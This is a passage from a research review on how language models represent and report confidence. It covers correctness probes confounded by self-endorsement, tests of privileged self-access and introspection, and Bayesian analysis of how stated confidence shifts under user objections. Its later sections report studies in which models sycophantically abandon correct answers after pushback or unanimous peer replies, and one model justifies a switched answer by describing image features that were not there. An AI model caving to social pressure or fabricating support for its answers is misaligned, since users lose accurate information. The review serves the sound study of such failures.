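The comparison leaves out stated confidence, which had done much worse than P(True) in early trials. Gekhman and colleagues' probe reads complete answers, while Xi and colleagues' probe reads the state just before the answer. This may explain why Gekhman and colleagues' probe was so much better at telling apart answers to the same question.

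### Correctness or the model's own endorsement

A probe learns from labels marking which answers were right, and the model had no access to those labels. The probe can rely equally well on anything that accompanies correctness in the training examples. One candidate is the model's own assessment of whether its answer is right, since models usually assess their answers correctly. A probe that detected this assessment would do well on most questions and fail where the assessment was wrong.

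Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, collected such failures from four instruction-tuned models with up to 14 billion parameters. The questions were mathematics problems and questions about film actors. Lu sampled eight answers to each, picked one right answer and one wrong one, and asked the model whether each was correct. Lu kept a pair only if the model's probability of "Yes" was at least 70% or at most 30% for both answers. This gives four groups:

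| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | A | B |
| Wrong answer | C | D |

A direction that tracks correctness should score group B higher than group C, and one that tracks endorsement should score group C higher. The hidden states come from the end of each answer, before the request to judge it.

Lu first computed a direction from correctness labels alone, by subtracting the average hidden state for wrong answers from the average for right ones. When Lu applied this direction to the other subject, it ranked C above B in all eight combinations of model and subject, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874, so it tracked the model's judgements even though Lu hadn't used them to compute it.

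Lu then separated the two influences. With $\mu$ as the average hidden state of a group, the two directions are

$$W_{\text{endorsed}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mu_A-\mu_B)+(\mu_C-\mu_D)\right]$$

$$W_{\text{correct}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mu_A-\mu_C)+(\mu_B-\mu_D)\right]$$

On groups B and C in the other subject, the endorsement direction predicted endorsement with AUROCs from 0.572 to 0.928. The correctness direction predicted correctness with AUROCs from 0.167 to 0.441, so it tended to score wrong answers higher than correct ones. The difference between the two directions remained after Lu adjusted for answer length and probability.

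The selection of cases limits how much this result counts against probes. Groups B and C contain only answers that the model confidently misjudged, so any measure based on the same evidence as the model's judgement will rank them the wrong way round. Lu does not estimate how common such answers are, and a probe could still predict correctness well on ordinary ones. However, the result weakens the argument that a probe must detect truth because it works on a new subject. If it instead detects whether the model endorses an answer, then the probe and the stated confidence are both expressions of the model's own opinion, even when they differ.

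Probes probably detect more than endorsement. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, a probe outperformed P(True), which measures endorsement directly, at detecting errors that the model always repeated. Some of that advantage could again come from the questions. In *Not One Belief*, a probe learned to predict correctness from Qwen2.5-7B's first answers to trivia questions. When a user asked the model to answer again and the model stayed wrong, the probe's output rose on 79 of 80 questions, so the probe was tracking persistence rather than truth. This pattern did not hold on new questions for four of the other models tested.

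### A comparison without correctness labels

Comparing a model's wording with its semantic entropy requires no outside labels, because semantic entropy is calculated from the model's own answers. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate how uncertain each answer sounded. Across three sets of factual questions, the average correlation between these ratings and semantic entropy was between 0.28 and 0.34 for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and 0.60 for Llama-3.1-70B.

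Refusals account for some of the weak association. A model that answers "I don't know" every time sounds very uncertain, but its semantic entropy is low because its answers all mean the same thing. The lowest correlation, 0.05, was for Llama-3.1-8B on PopQA, where it refused 43% of the questions.

Ji and colleagues also looked for a direction in the hidden states that controls the wording. They averaged the hidden states at the end of questions that drew uncertain-sounding answers, then subtracted the average for questions that drew certain-sounding ones. Adding the resulting vector made answers sound less certain, and subtracting it made them sound more certain. A vector from trivia questions also worked on the other two datasets. They conclude that a single direction governs verbal uncertainty, but steering can only show that this direction can change the wording, and other directions might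 change it too.

They then added the vector to answers that a detector had flagged as likely errors, scaling it by how far semantic entropy exceeded the uncertainty expressed in the wording. Confident wrong answers fell by about 30% on average. For Llama-3.1-8B, they fell from 32.4% to 22.3% of responses, while refusals rose from 19.1% to 27.9% and correct answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4%. Random vectors of similar strength produced about two fifths of this reduction, so part of the effect comes from disturbing the model, regardless of direction.

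Semantic entropy requires many samples, and a model writing one answer has no access to the others. Ji and colleagues therefore also tried probes that estimate both kinds of uncertainty from the end of the question. The reduction for Llama-3.1-8B was about half as large with these probes as with sampling, so a single pass contains some of the information that the wording leaves out.

### Whether the model uses what a probe can read

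A hidden state can contain information that later layers don't use. Suppose a hidden state contains the digits of 8,051, which equals 83 × 97. A powerful enough probe could learn to compute from those digits that the number is not prime, even if the model never did. Researchers often use linear probes to avoid this, because a weighted sum can do little computation of its own. But even information that a linear probe can extract may not affect what the model writes.

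In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) replaced one of a model's earlier results in multi-step arithmetic with a wrong one, such as a value ten times too large, and had the model continue. In small Qwen and Llama models, a linear probe distinguished altered contexts from unaltered ones with an AUROC above 0.98, but it was near chance at predicting whether the error would make the final answer wrong. The models' stated confidence did not help predict this either, because it fell into two values with about the same error rate.

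The near-chance result does not establish Goel and colleagues' conclusion that the models encode the error but do not act on it. When a probe gives almost every altered context a high score, its scores vary little, so they can hardly separate harmful errors from harmless ones, whether or not the model uses the signal.

A better test of whether a model uses a signal is to change the signal and see whether the model's behavior changes. If the model uses the accuracy direction that Miao and Ungar found, removing it while the model runs should change its statements or its decisions to abstain. In their removal test, they measured only how well a probe could still predict stated confidence. Kumaran came closer by steering Gemma 4 with a vector built from the option probabilities, after removing the part it shared with stated confidence. This still changed how often the model abstained. A signal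 related to correctness but distinct from stated confidence can therefore affect what that model does, which is better evidence of unreported confidence than a probe's accuracy.

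## Whether models know their own confidence better than an outsider could

A signal inside a model can predict the model's errors, and even affect its decisions, without containing information available only to that model. For example, if the signal reflects how hard a question looks, another model could get the same information from the question.

Privileged access is information a model has about itself that an equally capable outsider could not infer from the same text. To test for it, researchers have to check whether the model predicts itself better than an actual outsider (usually a second language model) does.

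### Predicting one's own responses

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models on 30,000 questions about their own behavior, then trained other models on the same number of questions about the first models' behavior. Each question was about a property of a hypothetical response, such as its second letter or whether it would be an even number. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and the test questions came from datasets left out of training. If both groups have only the first models' past behavior to go on, they should do equally well on new questions.

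| Predictor | Accuracy on Llama 70B's behavior | Accuracy on GPT-4o's behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model could, so a difference in general ability cannot explain the result. A shortage of examples cannot explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples. The models did need the training, because before it they were about as accurate as someone who always gave the most common answer.

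Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it further on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about GPT-4o's own behavior. On prompts where its response had changed, its self-predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time.

Binder and colleagues' finding most closely related to confidence is that Llama, after training, predicted its own answer probabilities better than a trained outsider did. If a model asked to name an animal writes "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should say "a" 70% of the time when asked for the second letter of its answer. On a similar animal task, Llama's predicted percentages were off by an average of 23.0 points before training and 8.7 after it, while the trained outsider's were off by 21.3. Llama could not have copied the percentages from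 its training examples, which contained only its most likely responses. Binder and colleagues call this match between predicted and actual percentages calibration, but it is closer to faithfulness.

Models do not have this advantage on every task. They could not predict the main character of a story they would write or the sentiment of a film review. Llama predicted whether it would change its answer after a hint or a challenge with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior with 76.5% accuracy. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also reports no advantage when Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B learned to predict their own responses to altered prompts. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers helped others predict its behavior more than explanations from models of other families did. The same was true of Gemma 3, which writes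 no separate reasoning text that could have informed its explanations.

Binder and colleagues suggest that models succeed by simulating themselves. A model asked for the second letter of its reply would work out the reply internally and then read off the letter. This would explain the failures on stories and reviews, which are too long to work out before writing the first word. It would also mean the model is redoing the original task more than observing an internal state.

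### A model and its near-twin

A model is more similar to itself than to any other model, so it could predict itself better without having privileged access. Llama and GPT-4o differ in their training data and design, so Llama may predict Llama better than GPT-4o does simply because it tends to process any text in a Llama-like way. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore asked whether a model predicts itself better than a nearly identical model does. They tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, without extra training.

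The main test used pairs of sentences, $S_1$ and $S_2$, that differ slightly and of which only one is grammatical. A model's internal preference is the difference between the log probabilities it gives them:

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

Song and colleagues also asked each model which sentence was better, or whether each sentence was acceptable, and calculated a second preference, $\Delta_{\text{asked}}$, from the probabilities of the possible replies. They then correlated every model's $\Delta_{\text{asked}}$ with every model's $\Delta_{\text{direct}}$. If a model can access its own probabilities, its $\Delta_{\text{asked}}$ should correlate more strongly with its own $\Delta_{\text{direct}}$ than with that of a very similar model.

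The replies showed no such advantage. Correlations between replies and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within one model, and were only about 0.03 lower on average between unrelated models. There was no significant difference between versions of a model that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. After adjusting for how similar two models' probabilities were, Song and colleagues found that models tracked their own probabilities slightly less well than expected. The results were similar when models chose the better next word for a text, even when the text was a random sequence of words and there was no right answer that could make the models agree.

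The comparison between nearly identical models is the most convincing evidence, but it covers only the 7- and 13-billion-parameter base models of one family, OLMo-2, which were not trained to answer questions. The larger instruction-tuned models had no nearly identical counterparts to compare with.

### Guessing one's own temperature

Whether a model has introspected also depends on the definition. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comsa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes a "lightweight" definition, under which an accurate report about an internal state counts as introspection if that state helped cause the report. In the paper's example, Gemini wrote a short sentence and then judged from it whether its sampling temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, it correctly answered "relatively low".

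Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that this definition is too broad. Suppose someone takes a sleeping patient's temperature and shows the patient the thermometer afterwards. The fever causes the reading, which causes the patient to report a fever, but anyone else could have read the thermometer. Song and colleagues would count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

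This definition suits confidence well. An outsider can always estimate a model's sampling agreement by asking the same question twenty times. A model that could state its agreement accurately in a single reply would still have privileged access, because it would need far less computation than the outsider.

To test the temperature example, Song, Lederman and colleagues asked two GPT and two Gemini models for factual, ordinary or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a computer game). The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual one, whatever the real setting. In a second experiment, other models guessed the temperature from the same sentences. Neither these models nor the ones that wrote the sentences did better than chance.

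The experiments support the objection to the lightweight definition, but they reveal little about whether models have access to their own confidence. The sampling program applies the temperature after the network has computed its scores, so a model could detect the setting only indirectly, for example by noticing that its text contained words to which it had given low probabilities. Comparing guessers also reveals little when they all perform at chance.

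### Predicting one's own accuracy

When models predict whether an answer is correct, an outsider may do better simply because it knows more.

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether their own and each other's answers to exam questions were correct. Qwen was better at judging both models' answers, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to its greater knowledge. To remove that advantage, they hid the answers and had the models predict from the question alone. Llama's predictions were then 77.6% accurate and Qwen's 78.2%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness.

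Those two accuracies are weak evidence for the conclusion. Llama answers 78.3% of these exam questions correctly, so predicting success every time would have been about as accurate. Comparing AUROCs would be more informative, because a constant prediction scores only 0.5.

Xiao and colleagues also trained one small model, Qwen3-8B, on the answers of eight models, including its own. It then predicted its own correctness with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 after training on its own answers alone. Learning from other models' successes and failures therefore helped it predict its own, though it also had more examples to learn from. This suggests that much of what makes an answer likely to be right is the same for every model.

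### When the outsider's own success stands in for the model's

Models often get the same questions right or wrong, which could also hide any privileged access they have. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, compared three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that any two were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. An outside model that can tell whether it knows an answer can therefore use that to predict whether another model knows it.

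In an invented example, two models are either both right or both wrong on 80 of 100 questions. One model, the outsider, predicts that the other will be right whenever the outsider itself is right, and wrong otherwise, so its predictions are correct 80% of the time. The other model uses a private signal that also predicts its own success correctly 80% of the time.

| Who answers correctly | Questions | Outsider's correct predictions | Model's correct predictions |
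|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Neither | 30 | 30 | 24 |
| Only the model | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Only the outsider | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 80 |

The model and the outsider are right on the same number of questions, although only the model has information about itself. They differ on 20 questions, where just one of them is right.

Ashuach and colleagues applied this idea to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each model answered questions from three factual datasets and two mathematical ones. The researchers trained some probes to predict whether a model would be right from its own hidden states at the end of the question, and others to predict this from the hidden states of another model given the same question. Across the full set of questions, only Gemma's correctness was predicted better by its own hidden states than by another model's, and only on the factual datasets.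 Gemma's hidden states were also usually the best outside predictors of the other two models' correctness, so they may simply contain more information about how difficult a question is.

The researchers then tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. They did not retrain the probes, because a probe trained on these questions could have learned to predict the opposite of the outsider's result. On factual questions, the probes on a model's own states now did better than the outsiders in all nine combinations of model and dataset. In mathematics they had no advantage, and on the school arithmetic problems the outsiders often did better.

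The size of the factual advantage, about 5%, is a share of the distance between the outsider's AUROC and a perfect score:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{own}}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{outsider}}}{1-\text{AUROC}_{\text{outsider}}}$$

When Ashuach and colleagues added the larger Qwen3-32B as a possible outsider, the original three models kept an advantage of 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC. The advantage remained significant on two datasets but was less consistent on the third, Mintaka. For Gemma on trivia questions, the difference of 0.034 closed 6.8% of the gap between the outsider's AUROC and a perfect score. This implies AUROCs of about 0.53 for Gemma's own probe and 0.50 for the outsider's, so both probes were close to guessing on the questions where the advantage appears. These figures average over layers, and choosing the best layer raised the advantage to between 0.030 and 0.081.

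Selecting these questions also makes the outsider's predictions worse. In the invented example, the outsider gets 0 of 20 right because its own success is a misleading guide to every one of them. Part of the measured advantage may therefore come from this misleading signal rather than from the model's information about itself. The result is still evidence of privileged access, since an outsider's hidden states can mislead in this way only if they contain information specific to that outsider. But it does not show how much a model would gain over an outsider on ordinary questions, where two of the three models gained nothing.

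On factual questions, the advantage was near zero in the early layers, became reliable about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network, and grew from there. Ashuach and colleagues think this is because models retrieve facts from memory, and retrieval can succeed in one model and fail in another. The difficulty of a mathematics problem depends more on its structure, which is available to every model.

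Even on factual questions, much of the probes' signal comes from the names and topics mentioned. When the models received only the names and nouns from each question, the probes kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance on the factual datasets. An outsider may not have this information, though, since a name can be familiar to one model and unfamiliar to another.

### Access without self-monitoring

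Even if a model clearly reported its own confidence more accurately than an outsider could estimate it, that would not show how the model produces its report. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that introspection in a strong sense requires both privileged access and second-order computation. They use "second-order" to mean that the report must come from a state that represents something about another internal state, such as "my answer was a guess".

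Self-simulation gives a model privileged access but doesn't require second-order computation, which would represent the model's own processing. A model that works out "cat" and reads off the letter "a" has represented a word and a letter, but nothing about its own processing. A model that put its probability for "Canberra" directly into words would have privileged access and be perfectly faithful without any self-monitoring. Evaluating whether "Canberra" is a good answer would not count as self-monitoring either, because the evaluation is about Australia rather than the model.

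Singh and colleagues reexamined experiments that seemed to show introspection. In one type, researchers sort sentences into two groups according to a model's hidden states, and the model must predict the groups from examples. A classifier given only the input word vectors, before any layer had processed them, did as well as Llama-3.1-8B. When the groups depended on an arbitrary direction in the hidden states, unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the larger group. The model could therefore have succeeded in the original task by reading the sentences, without introspection.

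In another type of experiment, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic steered Claude models toward a concept and asked whether they noticed an injected "thought". The prompt contains no trace of the steering, so any success requires privileged access. Singh and colleagues added trials without steering in which the prompt told the model to be obsessed with a concept. With one version of the instructions, Llama-3.1-70B correctly identified steering in 40.2% of steered trials and attributed the effect to the prompt in 37.6%. Its reports may therefore reflect only that something was unusual. A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a hidden state grew too large could also report that.

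An experiment by Plunkett and colleagues (2025) has been considered the best-controlled positive result. They trained GPT-4o to choose between options, such as apartments, on behalf of 100 invented people, each with random weights for five features of the options. The training data never stated the weights. When asked how much importance it gave each feature, the model gave answers that correlated at 0.54 with the weights behind its choices. The correlation was 0.10 for the original GPT-4o, which had not learned the weights. Nobody could guess random weights from the question, but an outsider could estimate them by watching enough choices, as the experimenters did. The model may also have stored a description of its preferences during training, which it could recall without monitoring any decision.

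Singh and colleagues suggest that an internal state would be stronger evidence if it generalized across the situations it supposedly represents, if later processing used it for purposes such as hedging, and if researchers could distinguish it from a simpler cue. Kumaran's steering of Gemma 4 meets part of this standard because it changed how often the model abstained. It does not show that the steered state represents the model's uncertainty rather than, say, the question's difficulty.

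### Replies to the negative results

Models may have privileged access even when experiments fail to find it. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger or closed models might have shown it in their grammar experiments. The models they tested also had no practice at the task, whereas the models Binder and colleagues tested predicted their own behavior well only after training. That training may have brought out an existing ability or created a new one.

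Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, raises a different problem, which is that the probability of a sentence reflects how likely a model is to write it, while a judgement reflects how the model interprets it as a reader. The two could draw on different knowledge, as speaking and understanding do in people. If so, a weak correlation between them would not be surprising, and neither measure would be the model's one true opinion.

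Pasternak tested 17 models on 282 pairs of sentences that differed only in which word had emphasis. For example, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" answers the question "Who did Phil give a book to?", but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" does not. When asked to choose, Gemma 4 31B picked the right sentence up to 95.3% of the time, far more often than it gave that sentence the higher probability. Pasternak attributes this gap to models rarely adding emphasis unprompted, which makes both sentences improbable and their comparison noisy. Replacing the capitals and other markers with random symbols reduced accuracy more for the probabilities than for the choices, as this explanation predicts. Song and colleagues' low correlations could therefore partly reflect noise in the probabilities.

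Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the internal computation of eight open models and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers separated altered runs from unaltered ones with an AUROC of 0.5007 (chance is 0.5), and a statistical test ruled out an advantage over chance of more than 0.0015. A model specially trained to report such changes scored close to 1, so the test could detect the ability. Probes on two of the models without this training identified altered runs with accuracies of 75.0% and 95.8%, so those models contained information about the changes that they could have reported. These checks make the negative result much stronger evidence than a missing difference between two models that both perform at chance, though it concerns artificial changes to a model rather than its ordinary uncertainty.

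### How little of the evidence concerns stated confidence

None of the main comparisons tests the percentages or hedges that a user sees. Ashuach and colleagues used probes on questions before the model had written anything. Xiao and colleagues trained models to judge correctness and measured the probability of "yes", which resembles P(True). The grammar experiments used the probabilities of short replies. The experiments by Binder and colleagues and the temperature experiments used the models' written answers, but those answers were about letters, numbers and settings.

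In Ferrara's experiment, Qwen2.5-7B gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but its confidence in that answer was lower when its computation had been altered, with an AUROC of 0.647. Its confidence therefore contained information about its internal state that its answer did not. However, this happened in only one model, and the alteration may have lowered confidence through some general disruption. Xiao and colleagues had Qwen3-32B state its confidence in Llama-3.1-8B's answers to exam questions, and these ratings separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.833. An outsider's stated confidence can thus be quite informative without access to the model that answered, although Qwen3-32B is larger and probably knew more of the answers.

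A direct test would give a model and a nearly identical model the same text and have each state its confidence in the first model's answers. Researchers would then check which model's ratings correlate better with how often the first model's sampled answers agree. Correlation is the right measure because it would not change if the ownership bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found raised all of the first model's ratings by the same amount.

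## How stated confidence changes under pushback and repeated questions

Most of the experiments so far measure confidence once, soon after an answer. In a chat, the user may then object, agree or ask again, and the model's confidence may change. Some changes are reasonable, because an objection can be evidence that the answer is wrong. Deciding whether a model is unstable therefore requires knowing how far its confidence should have moved.

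### How far confidence should move

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. A model is 80% confident in B, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time says A. If B is correct, the adviser had a 30% chance of saying A, and if A is correct, a 70% chance. Bayes' rule combines these numbers:

$$P(B \mid \text{adviser says } A) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63$$

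The model should keep its answer but lower its confidence from 80% to about 63%. If the adviser had also said B, its confidence should have risen to 90%. Opposing advice should therefore move the model's confidence more than supporting advice here (17 points versus 10), so a stronger reaction to disagreement is not in itself a bias.

The calculation assumes that the adviser's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. If both tend to fail on the same questions, disagreement is weaker evidence. An adviser who is right on 80% of the questions the model gets right and 30% of those it gets wrong is still right 70% of the time overall, but its objection should lower the model's confidence only to 73%.

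Even "Are you sure?" can be evidence that an answer is wrong. If users ask it after 20% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, a model that was 80% confident should lower its confidence to 67%. But asking the model to rate the same answer in different words provides no evidence about whether the answer is right, so its confidence should stay the same.

### Advice from another model

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) compared the behavior of several models, mainly Gemma 3 12B, with Bayes' rule. A later version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. In the preprint's main experiment, Gemma chose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second prompt told Gemma that another model, with an accuracy between 50% and 100%, had picked the same option or the other one, or hid that model's choice. This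 other model was fictitious, so the researchers could set its answer and accuracy. They also either showed Gemma its first answer or replaced it with "xx".

Gemma never stated a confidence in this experiment. The researchers used the probability of the option's letter, rescaled to match accuracy. The table shows how far Gemma's final confidence in its first answer was above or below the value from Bayes' rule, on average:

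| Advice | Own answer hidden | Own answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agrees | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Disagrees | −0.30 | +0.09 |

Showing Gemma its own answer raised its confidence by 0.21, although the answer contained no new information about the city. When the prompt attributed the answer to another model of similar size, showing the answer no longer made Gemma less likely to switch, which fits the ownership bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found. Gemma wasn't just copying its earlier reply, since in a simple task about even numbers it changed a wrong answer planted there 74.5% of the time, but its own answer only 8.8% of the time.

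On average, when Gemma's own answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule implies, and supporting advice moved it 1.10 times as far. At a ratio of 2.58, the 80% in the example would fall to 37% instead of 63%, and the model would switch to A. However, the average combines very different cases. When an opposing adviser is always right, the ratio cannot exceed 1, because Bayes' rule lowers the confidence to zero. When Bayes' rule implies almost no change, the ratio can be very large.

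Letter probabilities may also exaggerate the reaction if the model follows the best-guess policy, but this cannot explain why Gemma followed advice it should have ignored. When the adviser was no better than chance, Gemma switched answers half the time at an initial confidence of 0.77. With advisers that were 60% and 70% accurate, it did so at 0.92 and 0.96. A model that applied Bayes' rule and chose the more probable answer would switch only when its initial confidence was below 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70, respectively.

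In an ordinary chat, the model can see its earlier answer, and the resulting boost in confidence largely offsets its overreaction to opposing advice. Kumaran and colleagues subtracted this boost and found that opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence about twice as far as it should have. But Gemma's final confidence, which included the boost, was 0.09 too high on average. GPT-4o showed both biases. OpenAI's o1-preview also tended to keep answers it could see, but the researchers had no access to its probabilities.

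### Objecting and supplying an answer

A user who writes "No, it's Sydney" both objects and supplies an answer. In *Not One Belief* (October 2026), Duc-Vinh Tran separates the two by sending different second messages after the same first answer. The most detailed results are for Qwen2.5-7B on 200 trivia questions, of which it first got 119 right and 81 wrong:

| User's second message | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Change in stated confidence |
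|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 | −0.10 |
| Agrees | 2 | 8 | −0.10 |
| Objects, gives no answer | 12 | 71 | −0.16 |
| Gives the right answer | 57 | 10 | −0.08 |
| Objects and gives the right answer | 65 | 15 | −0.15 |
| Gives a wrong answer | 1 | 77 | −0.14 |
| Objects and gives a wrong answer | 0 | 30 | −0.17 |

When the user supplied the right answer, most of the apparent losses were scoring errors, because the first answer was already a version of the correct one.

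In every full-size combination of model and dataset that Tran kept, giving the right answer fixed at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing. But an objection alone made Qwen abandon 71 of its 119 right answers, so objecting can clearly make a model drop its answer without directing it to a better one. Tran concludes that the supplied answer changes the model's response and the objection does not. This holds for correcting errors, but not for abandoning right answers.

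Qwen was poor at telling whether a user's answer was right. When the user gave an answer without objecting to Qwen's, Qwen corrected 70% of its errors if given the right answer and abandoned 65% of its correct answers if given a wrong one. Microsoft's Phi-4 was more selective. When the user objected and gave an answer, it accepted 50 corrections and changed only 8 right answers to wrong ones.

Qwen answered 81 questions incorrectly and was still wrong on all of them when asked a second time. Repeating the questions up to the fifth turn corrected two of the errors, and starting a new chat corrected none. When the prompt allowed Qwen to abstain, it abstained on 94% of these questions, but also on 62% of those it had consistently answered correctly. Supplying the right answer corrected 75% to 95% of the errors, depending on the wording.

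Two preregistered follow-ups on four models gave similar results. Under the planned scoring, messages that did not contain an answer each fixed less than 15% of the persistent errors, though one reached 15% for Llama-3-8B under alternative labels. The best retrieved sentence containing the answer fixed 67% to 76% of errors, while the best one without it fixed 2% to 12%. Retrieved sentences without the answer also reduced accuracy on questions the models had previously answered correctly, from 100% to between 30% and 78%.

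### Four signals in one conversation

*Not One Belief* also tracks three internal measures alongside stated confidence. One is the answer's length-adjusted token probability, and another is P(True). The third is a probe that Tran trained to predict whether first answers were correct and then left unchanged. These are the average changes for Qwen2.5-7B:

| User's second message | Stated | Token probability | Probe | P(True) |
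|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Agrees | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Objects and gives a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Objects and gives the right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell even when the user agreed, which Bayes' rule does not justify, and when a correction raised accuracy from 59.5% to 84.5%. This general decline occurred on all six of its datasets, but only in this model. Phi-4's stated confidence rose after all four messages. Llama-3-8B's ratings were mostly zero, and Qwen3-8B rarely produced a readable one, so the pattern could not be confirmed in either model.

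The probe's tendency to rise on errors that the model keeps is also limited. On new questions, it persisted only in Qwen2.5-7B (a rise of 0.32 after a repeated question) and Llama-3-8B (0.20). The disagreement between the signals does generalize. After a repeated question, token probability rose in three of four further models, while the probe's average output fell in three of the four and P(True) barely changed in any.

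When the user objected and gave a wrong answer, P(True) fell by 0.85 on the questions where Qwen switched from right to wrong, a drop that the averages don't show. The score still separated right from wrong second answers with an AUROC of 0.86, so it seems to apply to the answer Qwen had just adopted. If so, Qwen accepted the user's answer even though it assigned that answer a low probability of being true.

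After the same message, average stated confidence fell from 0.28 to 0.10 and accuracy fell from 0.59 to 0.44, so the model remained far too unsure even though the ECE of its stated confidence improved from 0.50 to 0.38. The AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.56 to 0.73, while that of token probability fell from 0.85 to 0.63. Which signal a single-turn study would find better therefore depends on whether it tested the model before or after the message.

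Most of these analyses are exploratory. Tran predicted that stated confidence would rise under persuasion, but it fell. The probe also missed a preregistered target for outperforming stated confidence.

### "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong!"

In 2023, the FlipFlop experiment by Laban and colleagues showed that asking models "Are you sure?" often made them change their answers and lowered their accuracy. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, tested newer models on 200 mathematics and reasoning questions and compared the effects of asking "Are you sure?" and saying "You are wrong!"

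| Model | First answers right | Lost after "Are you sure?" | Lost after "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 93 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 30 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 | 14 |

No model corrected more than 18 errors after either message. GPT-5.2 lost more than twice as many right answers after the question as after the flat objection, although an objection should normally be stronger evidence of a mistake. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost more after the objection. A common rule for weighing evidence would not produce both patterns, so the models seem to have learned different responses to these phrases.

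Saadat and Nemzer asked for confidence in a separate branch of the conversation, so they did not measure how the challenges changed it. Their confidence score adds the stated percentage for a right answer and subtracts it for a wrong one. They call Gemini 3 Pro, which averaged 69.0, the best aligned. But a model with Gemini's accuracy that always stated 100% confidence would also average 69.0, so the score is no evidence that Gemini was more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

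Comparing high-confidence answers with low-confidence ones is a better test of whether models are weighing evidence, because the same objection should overturn a 60% belief more easily than a 99% one. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) measures a model's certainty when it first sees a question, then has the user propose a different answer. Instruction-tuned versions of OLMo-2, Mistral and Llama-3.1 abandoned high- and low-certainty answers alike, which the paper calls compliance. Qwen2.5 abandoned nearly all its least certain answers but only about a quarter of its most certain ones. In the advice study, Gemma behaved more like Qwen2.5, resisting opposing advice when its initial confidence was high enough.

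### Answers that change while confidence stays the same

A model can reverse its answer and report nearly the same confidence as before. In *Geometric Parrots*, Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026) asked ten commercial models open-ended questions about computer-generated images. The models gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 1, then saw three identical replies, supposedly from peers, that contradicted them. The replies were correct if the model's first answer was wrong, and incorrect otherwise. In a control condition, the researchers only asked for a final answer.

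| Model | Right answers abandoned, points above control | Mean confidence before | Mean confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 61.3 | 0.917 | 0.951 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46.8 | 0.677 | 0.671 |
| Inkling | 40.0 | 0.927 | 0.877 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16.2 | 0.751 | 0.737 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.0 | 0.950 | 0.957 |

Average confidence changed by no more than 0.079 across all models and conditions, including one with real replies from other models. In one example, one model changed its correct answer and another kept it, but both reported 0.99 confidence before and after. The model that changed its answer justified the new one by describing three holes that were not in the image.

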